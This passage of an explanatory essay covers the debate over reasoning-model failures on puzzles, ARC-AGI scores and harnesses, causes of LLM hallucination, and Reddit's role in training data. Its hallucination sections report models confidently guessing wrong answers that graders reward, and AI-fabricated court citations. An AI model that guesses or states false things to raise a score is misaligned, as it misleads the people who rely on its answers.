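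Two other findings seemed especially damaging. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help either, even though the models then only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

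### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which he said Anthropic's Claude Opus had written. Lawsen argued that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full solution for 15 discs needs about 328,000 tokens, while Claude could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

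He also found a plain error in another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Apple's team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible, and gave the models no credit on those versions.

The output limit can explain only some of the failures. Claude's limit has room for the twelve-disc solution, which takes 4,095 moves or about 41,000 tokens, but not for the thirteen-disc solution, which takes about 82,000 tokens. But the models had already failed at eight discs, where the answer takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges these earlier failures and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. One model did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

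In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They also showed that the models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before they could run out of space. With eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, which is hard to explain as the models stopping early.

Lawsen's programs show that the models had the right procedure available, but not that the models worked it out themselves. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, as Apple's team pointed out when it refused to let models use tools. Both sides could be right, since a model may know the procedure and still make mistakes when carrying it out step by step.

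Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still ran into trouble at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving the same discs back and forth without making progress.

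On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model did much better than Apple's results suggested. It reliably moved 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four, but this required almost no planning. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, which keeps every actor next to their own agent, and the model only had to repeat this pattern for 197 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution.

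A narrower version of Apple's criticism therefore still holds. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text, even when they had the procedure and enough room to finish. Some also failed at short puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the failure shows the same dependence on familiar material that McCoy's group found with ciphers.

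### Why accuracy falls so suddenly

Small errors can cause a sudden collapse in performance, so a collapse does not necessarily mean that a model has stopped reasoning. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suppose that attention, the mechanism by which a model determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one, is slightly inaccurate each time it is used. They also suppose that these inaccuracies add up over a long task and that the model writes a wrong token once their sum passes a threshold.

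Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise per token, and the other counts the directions in which an error can push the answer. With two such directions, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table uses an invented noise level of r = 0.0001 and compares the result with the simpler assumption behind LeCun's argument, that errors are independent. Both start from the same accuracy at a length of 50.

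| Length of task (c) | Errors that add up | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 96% |
| 200 | 22% | 93% |
| 400 | 6% | 86% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy could fall from 98% to 6% with only three more discs, even though the model's method has not changed. This would also explain why putting the procedure in the prompt doesn't help.

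Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models. It usually fitted the results well, and better than the assumption of independent errors, but it failed completely in one case. They also found some evidence that models apply inconsistent procedures in arithmetic. The formula doesn't explain why models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, or why some failed at a crossing that takes 11 moves. But it shows that a steep fall in accuracy is weak evidence that a model can't reason.

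Models can also manage longer plans than before. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the leading models found several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps. These puzzles differ from the disc puzzle, so the results don't show how many discs GPT-5 could move, but models are no longer generally limited to about 100 correct steps.

### ARC's puzzles

Even the disguised planning problems come with complete rules, but in Chollet's ARC puzzles the solver has to discover the rule. For example, a puzzle might show three small grids containing closed green outlines, each next to a copy with the outlines filled in yellow. The solver gets a fourth grid with outlines of other shapes and has to produce the matching copy, with every cell correct. Each puzzle uses a different rule because ARC is meant to test how efficiently a system learns something new, which Chollet calls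 intelligence.

Most AI systems solved fewer than 20% of the ARC puzzles in the benchmark's first five years, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The best entry in the 2024 ARC Prize competition, which limited computing power, scored 55.5%. GPT-4o solved about 5%.

In December 2024 the ARC competition's organisers tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, on unpublished puzzles. It solved 75.7% at a cost then estimated at about $20 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, or about $3,400 per puzzle at the same rate. This was the clearest sign yet that reasoning models could solve problems unlike those in ordinary web text. But OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, so the format was familiar.

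ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with puzzles that combine several rules, followed in 2025. In May 2025 the best language models solved 3.0% of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and OpenAI's own table from September 2026 includes a score of 95.0%. On the original puzzles, Opus 5 scored 97.5%.

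A high score on the original test does not require a large general model. The survey describes a network that solved 45% of the test's puzzles with only 7 million parameters, less than a fifty-thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3. Such a small network can't hold much general knowledge. Its success supports Chollet's warning that researchers can build skill at a task into a system without making it broadly intelligent.

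### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. The new format also tests exploration and memory.

The score also depends on how many actions a player uses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the formula for each level that a player completes:

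score = (actions used by a human reference player ÷ actions used by the AI)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI scores 1%. No level can score more than 100%, and a level the AI fails to finish scores zero. The reference player at launch was the second-best of ten people who had never seen the game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. People could complete every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score on the public games at 48%.

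Scores on the unpublished games rose quickly. These all come from ARC Prize's own standard setup:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first score is from April 2026 and the last is from September. After the 7.8% result, Alberto predicted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year if the trend continued.

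### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day, with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game's state, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can see.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses, each at several reasoning settings. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

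| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The like-for-like figure for comparisons between companies is 62.7%. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits making this mistake in its own coverage. An EconoTimes report from late October 2026 still gives both scores and notes that OpenAI emphasised the higher one in its announcement.

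The higher score is legitimate, however. OpenAI had shown in July that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its brief notes. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised older material, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about one sixth as many tokens.

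The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted part of this argument. He objects to a harness that contains knowledge about the test, but not to general features that any customer can use. The distinction matters because a specialised harness can account for much of a model's score. At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game with a harness that people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

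Longer reasoning explains only part of Astra's success. With the Provider Adapter, raising the reasoning setting from none to maximum added less than two points. Preserving earlier work made a much bigger difference than thinking longer about each move. More reasoning helped mainly when the harness discarded that work, and even then the low setting did worse than no reasoning.

### Long inputs

Summaries may also help because models tend to use information less reliably as their input gets longer. RULER, a 2024 test from Nvidia, includes tasks such as finding several facts in a long text or following a chain of references through it. GPT-4's average score fell from 96.6% with 4,000 tokens of input to 81.2% with 128,000.

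NoLiMa, a 2025 test from researchers including a team at Adobe, made it harder to find a fact in a long text by removing words shared by the question and the relevant passage. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. The model can't find the answer by matching words and has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o was right 99.3% of the time with short texts but only 69.7% with 32,000 tokens.

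Reasoning models can still become less accurate as their input grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than the other two models that Raju and Netrapalli tested, but its accuracy also fell as they gave it longer lists to reverse. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that a fuller input can slightly impair performance, but its experiment changed two settings at once, so it doesn't show how large this effect is.

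### General ability or training for the test

Scores on the two later versions of ARC rose in a similar way. The leading models scored close to zero at first, then came near the top of the scale within about a year and a half on the earlier version and six months on the latest. Either the models became generally better at working out unfamiliar rules, or developers trained them on each kind of puzzle after seeing what it looked like.

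Low initial scores on a new version of ARC-AGI don't show which explanation is right, because ARC Prize deliberately picks tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness also lowered some models' scores.

There is good evidence that training for a puzzle format contributes to higher scores. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on ARC puzzles, and the best models of the following May solved only 3.0% of the next version. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's result on that test with its result on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved on Opus 4.8 far less. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another that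 combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of that type, but Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and his test can't show what data the company used.

But memorised answers can't explain the results in either games or planning, even if a model has trained on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 games behind the official scores are unpublished, so a model still has to discover each game's rules by playing. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It also wrote its own compact notation for keeping track of objects and planning moves. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well with random strings as with ordinary names, even in domains it didn't recognise.

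Chollet's definition takes into account how much practice a system has had before the test. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a new game, but not how many similar games it may have played in training. Human players also have experience with games, though probably much less than a developer could give a model. So although Astra has matched people at learning a new game of this kind, its score doesn't show that it would learn an unfamiliar kind of task as efficiently.

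Reasoning models have most likely acquired a real ability to work out and apply rules in small, closed worlds, and much of that ability probably comes from practice on similar problems. Results on Witness suggest that the ability weakens when familiar rules combine in unfamiliar ways. ARC Prize itself does not call Astra AGI, partly because the organization's games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a game.

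## Why models state false things and whether that can be fixed

Reasoning can't reveal the date on which the singer Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold, whereas a player can work out the rules of an ARC game by trying things. A model has to recall the date from its training text, look it up, or decline to answer. In 2024, leading models often gave wrong answers to such questions instead.

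### How often the models of 2024 were wrong

The question about *Cry Pretty* comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), paid workers wrote its 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that would not change over time. A second worker answered each question independently, and the team kept only questions where the two answers matched. After a third worker answered 1,000 of the questions, the team estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagreed.

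The models answered from memory, and a grading program marked each answer as correct, wrong or not attempted.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% |

Error rates on everyday questions would have been much lower, because the workers could use a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. This may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, but Anthropic's models, which were not used to select the questions, also did badly.

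Reasoning training improved factual accuracy far less than it improved mathematics. The rate of wrong answers was 12.7 percentage points lower for o1-preview than for GPT-4o, but about two-thirds of that difference came from declining more questions and the rest from answering more of them correctly.

Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to estimate it along with each answer. But when the researchers asked the same question 100 times, answers that came up more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer it gave 70 times out of 100 was right about 70% of the time. A user who asks only once can't use this frequency to judge whether an answer is reliable.

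### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions, although it got most of them wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) traced how models came to behave this way. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the BigScience research project's open BLOOM family. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reorganising information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

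Larger models and models with post-training gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. For nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models, the researchers could compare the same pretrained model with and without post-training, so differences in pretraining can't explain that part of the result.

However, much of the early models' avoidance was accidental. A purely pretrained model may respond to a question with text that isn't an answer, which Zhou and colleagues counted as avoidance. Replacing such a response with a wrong answer makes the failure harder to notice, though it doesn't make the model less honest. In a separate study, the researchers asked people to check the models' answers, and the participants often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable mainly on easy additions and many anagrams, which are simple to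 check.

Post-trained models got more hard questions wrong than easy ones, but they did not avoid hard questions much more often. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty and still made mistakes on simple ones. Someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will reasonably trust it with 3,913 + 92, and may not notice when it gets the answer wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated what share of a model's failures were wrong answers rather than avoided questions. The same calculation for SimpleQA gives 98% for GPT-4o, 84% for o1-preview and 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When GPT-4o didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, whereas Claude declined about half the time. Zhou's study included no models after GPT-4 and none that use search or long reasoning, so its trend doesn't necessarily apply to later models.

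### Rare facts

The correct answers to many of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4o got wrong were probably in its training text. Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of the benchmark's 4,326 questions, and pretraining sets usually include it. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact that was in its training text.

How often a fact appears in the training data makes a large difference to whether a model gets it right. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a SimpleQA question that asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985, these would be the documents that name both Comrie and Akiko Kumahira. The more such documents there were, the more likely a model was to answer correctly.

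The count is approximate because a document can name two people without mentioning their marriage. Common facts may also be easier to guess. Still, the pattern resembles the one that Udandarao's group found for pictures. Larger models recalled rare facts better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. Giving the model relevant documents along with the question reduced its dependence on the training text.

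### A floor under the error rate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains why rare facts cause false statements and not just silence. Kalai and Vempala, with other researchers mostly at OpenAI, extended the argument to questions and to answers of "I don't know" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

It builds on a method that Alan Turing devised to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, drawn at random from a large body of text, include 200 about people who appear only once. These make up 20% of the sample, so Turing's estimate is that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people not in the sample.

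A pretrained model learns to state birthdays about as often as its training text does, including for people whose birthdays it has never seen. Nothing else in the text reveals those dates, so it has to pick one of 365, of which 364 are wrong. Its expected error rate is

0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

The theorem in the 2025 paper gives a lower limit that holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

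Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.20, m = 364 and N = 100 million, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is zero. With a million examples, it falls to about 8%. The limit is therefore close to s only when the training set is very large, as it is for web text.

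The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model gives answers it rates as fairly probable and how often those answers occur in the text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because a model that gave such answers too often or too rarely could reduce its training penalty by adjusting their probabilities. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ and predict the text badly.

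The theorem covers only facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. It doesn't cover the capitals of countries, which appear so often in the training text that models rarely get them wrong. It also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way, that people ask questions in the same proportions as in the training text, and that the text contains no errors. These conditions are unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors when the conditions don't hold.

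The word "fact" also has an unusual meaning in the original argument. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. For a model trained only on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination.

The theorem already assumes perfect text, so cleaning up web text could not remove all of these errors. Falsehoods on web pages add further errors, some of which post-training can reduce. More text would lower the minimum error rate only if it repeated facts that had previously appeared once. The web is therefore partly responsible for these errors, both because it mentions many facts so rarely and because it contains mistakes.

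The theorem applies to any system that reproduces the statistics of a body of text, however it generates its answers, so writing one token at a time is not the cause either. The theorem supports critics who blame training models to predict text, but not LeCun's argument that errors accumulate from token to token.

The floor applies to pretrained models, but not to every system that developers can build from them. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to anything else. This shows that false statements are avoidable in principle, but few people would want such a limited assistant. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either make some invalid statements or fail to cover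 the full range of valid ones.

### Why grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a random guess at an unknown birthday, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point, scores better than a blank.

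Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and the version they release. If two models have the same knowledge but only one expresses uncertainty, the other will score higher by guessing.

This shows that an incentive existed, but not how much of the guessing in any released model resulted from it. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined a third of SimpleQA's questions even though Anthropic competed on much the same benchmarks as OpenAI, so a company could evidently resist the incentive. Post-training may have added to the problem directly. Zhou and colleagues note that it has usually penalised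 answers that hedge or sound uncertain. OpenAI also found that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues propose an old remedy from school exams, which is to deduct points for wrong answers. To make a guess worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

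p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points and should decline.

Applying such penalties to the SimpleQA results changes the ranking. The table shows points per 100 questions.

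| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | −22.6 | −144.2 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | −5.4 | −101.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | −7.2 | −79.4 |
| Always declining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude ranks last of the three models without a penalty and first with a penalty of 3. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have answered fewer questions if someone had.

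To avoid this problem, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the scoring rule in the prompt. They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of late 2025. The models declined more often when the rule penalized errors more heavily, but not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

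The researchers then tried to reduce errors by having each model answer a question twice, compare its two answers and decline if they disagreed. This uses the same clue that Wei's team had found in repeated answers. Under the usual grading, with no scoring rule in the prompt, the method reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, even zero, because the model then chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

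### Answers from memory since 2024

A model can make fewer false statements by recalling more facts or by declining more often. The number of correct answers measures recall, but many published comparisons use scores that combine recall with declining. The F-score, for example, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempts. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave far fewer correct answers but still scored 35.0 because it declined so many questions.

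By September 2025 the best scores were somewhat higher. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, removed duplicates, corrected faulty answers and balanced the topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. The researchers work for Google, which makes Gemini, and the questions differ from the original set, so this is only a rough sign of progress.

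Tests that use short questions may also overstate how accurate models are in longer answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for the same facts separately and as part of a longer request. A model might give the year of Einstein's birth correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy depended on a fact's position in the answer, and correct and incorrect statements each tended to come in runs. This is further evidence that errors cluster, whereas LeCun's formula assumes they are independent.

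Figures from late 2026 suggest a larger improvement, but they come second-hand from the website Auton AI News. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in a November test by the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cut the rate of factual errors on the company's internal tests from 53.6% to 16.7%. Because the tests differ, the figures don't show which model is more accurate.

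Gemini could have achieved its result without an exceptional memory, mainly by declining to answer when it didn't know, which GPT-4o rarely did. Suppose it answered half the questions correctly (an invented figure). If 4.2% is a share of all questions, it declined nearly 46% of them. If 4.2% is instead a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, as in Zhou's calculation, it gave wrong answers to only about 2% of all questions.

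### Looking things up

A model that declines to answer is of limited use to someone who needs the answer. Retrieval can supply facts that a model can't reproduce from its training, and by 2024 some companies were promising that it would prevent hallucinations. The legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and its competitor Thomson Reuters. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not adjust it to fit the results. The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but still did so between 17% and 33% of the time.

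Web search changes the kinds of mistakes a model can make. The model may fail to find a relevant page, or find one that is wrong, as when Google's AI Overviews repeated jokes from Reddit in 2024. It may also misreport an accurate page, which better recall of its training data would not necessarily prevent.

A benchmark from February 2026 called HalluHard helps to separate them. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany wrote 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asked two follow-up questions about each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives the average hallucination rates:

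| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

GPT-5.2 did better than Claude from memory but worse with search, so using sources well is partly a separate ability from remembering facts. Both companies have since released newer models. The rates are also higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose difficult subjects where a correct answer depends on specific sources.

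Longer reasoning helped less than one might expect. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its standard one.

HalluHard checks whether a cited source exists and, separately, whether it supports the claim. On the research questions, search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of claims not supported by the source from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even with search, unsupported claims were about four times as common as faulty references. Some of these are probably reading errors. In others, the model may have cited a real page but filled in details from memory, and the two kinds of error look the same in the results.

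Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing conclusive, the usual grading still rewards an answer over admitting failure. Search also can't find facts that nobody has published, such as a private person's birthday.

Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, a court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight made-up quotations. Growing use of AI may account for much of the increase, so the rise doesn't show that models became less accurate. Lawyers can find out whether a case exists by looking it up, but they have to read it to check that it supports their argument.

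## What Reddit contributed to training data

Reddit is a collection of discussion forums, called subreddits, whose users vote posts and comments up or down. When people say that a language model was "trained on Reddit", they can mean several things. Developers have used Reddit's votes to choose other web pages for training, trained models on the posts themselves, and trained quality filters to select writing similar to the site's popular answers. Some AI products also look up Reddit posts when a user asks a question. These uses affect a model's answers in different ways, and some don't involve training the model on Reddit's own text.

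### Choosing pages by their votes

The association between language models and Reddit goes back largely to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. The company wanted a large and varied set of web pages, but found that much of Common Crawl was unintelligible, and paying people to sort through it would have cost too much. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI instead collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to, provided the link had received at least 3 karma. OpenAI did not collect the Reddit posts themselves or the discussions below them.

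This threshold was low because a new post starts with one point from its author and needed only two more upvotes than downvotes from everyone else. Radford and colleagues treated the score as a rough sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational or just funny.

The resulting dataset, WebText, started from 45 million links posted before the end of 2017. After the team removed duplicates, Wikipedia articles and non-English pages, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totalling 40 gigabytes of text. At four characters per token, that is about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3. *WebText Background*, from the open imitation OpenWebText2, calls Reddit's decentralised curation the dataset's key innovation.

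It is less clear how much the votes improved the model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) claimed that the filter produced better data than Common Crawl. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction without any training on those tests, but it also had more than ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor. Radford and colleagues did not train a model of the same size on unfiltered pages, so their results can't show how much the filter helped.

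OpenAI relied on the idea even more for GPT-3 in 2020. It gathered links over a longer period to make WebText2, which held 19 billion tokens, or about 4% of the text available for training. OpenAI gave WebText2 a weight of 22% in the training mixture, so the model was trained on its pages several times as often as it would have been under proportional sampling. The company also trained a classifier to select Common Crawl pages that resembled WebText, so Reddit users' votes also influenced the Common Crawl part of the mixture, which had a weight of 60%.

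Li and colleagues used Reddit more directly as an example of good writing when they trained DataComp-LM's classifier partly on popular answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit for simple explanations.

### Posts as training text

The best figures for Reddit's own text come from Dolma, the Allen Institute for AI's open training set. *Dolma* lists 89 billion tokens of Reddit posts and comments out of 3,059 billion, or 2.9%. (A later passage in the paper gives 80 billion, which would be 2.6%.) Common Crawl supplied 81%. Reddit's share is about twenty times that of Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined.

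The Dolma team started with Reddit posts from December 2005 to March 2023 and discarded opening posts shorter than 400 characters, as well as comments that were shorter than 500 characters or had fewer than three votes. It also excluded 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that contained a lot of sexual or other adult material. The length rule alone removes nearly all one-line jokes and insults, along with short but correct answers, so the remaining text was not much like what a visitor to Reddit sees.

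The team also trained models with 1.2 billion parameters to compare three ways of turning a branching discussion into documents. One kept every post and comment as a separate document, another joined the comments of a thread into a dialogue, and the third combined the opening post with all the replies. Models trained on separate documents did best on the team's tests. The researchers suspected that the artificial layout of the combined threads hurt performance, but didn't investigate further. They used separate documents in the finished dataset, so it contains replies without the messages they answer. This gives a model less chance to learn from the dataset how a discussion develops, or that a reply was sarcastic.

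The team did not compare models trained with and without Reddit text, so none of this shows whether it made the models better or worse. The team found that models trained on mixed sources, such as Dolma, predicted varied kinds of writing better than models trained on Common Crawl pages alone. Reddit may have contributed to this, but so may code, books and scientific papers.

Other open datasets used even less Reddit text. The breakdown of LLaMA's training data has no separate entry for Reddit, and neither does RedPajama v1, an attempt to reproduce that data. Some Reddit pages may still have entered these datasets through Common Crawl.

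No leading developer has published how much Reddit text it uses. Google and OpenAI have licensed Reddit's content, but a licence shows only that a company may use the text. Reddit's 3% share of Dolma was one research group's choice and is a poor basis for guessing its share of the training data for GPT-4o or its successors.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews to all users in the United States. The feature shows short generated answers above ordinary search results. Soon afterwards, it advised someone whose cheese was sliding off a pizza to use glue, based on a joke in a Reddit thread. This is the most famous bad answer from Reddit, but it probably had nothing to do with training.

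Google explained that AI Overviews first searches the company's index for relevant pages, and a language model then writes an answer based on the top results rather than from training data alone. The glue advice was an example of sarcastic or "troll-y" forum content that the system had treated as serious. Google gave three general causes of wrong answers: misunderstanding the question, misunderstanding the language of a page, and a lack of good pages on the subject.

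The last of these explains another notorious answer, about how many rocks a person should eat. Hardly anyone had asked the question before and hardly any serious page addressed it, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website. Reddit played no part, but the mistake was much the same. The search found a page on exactly the right subject, and the system didn't recognise it as satire.

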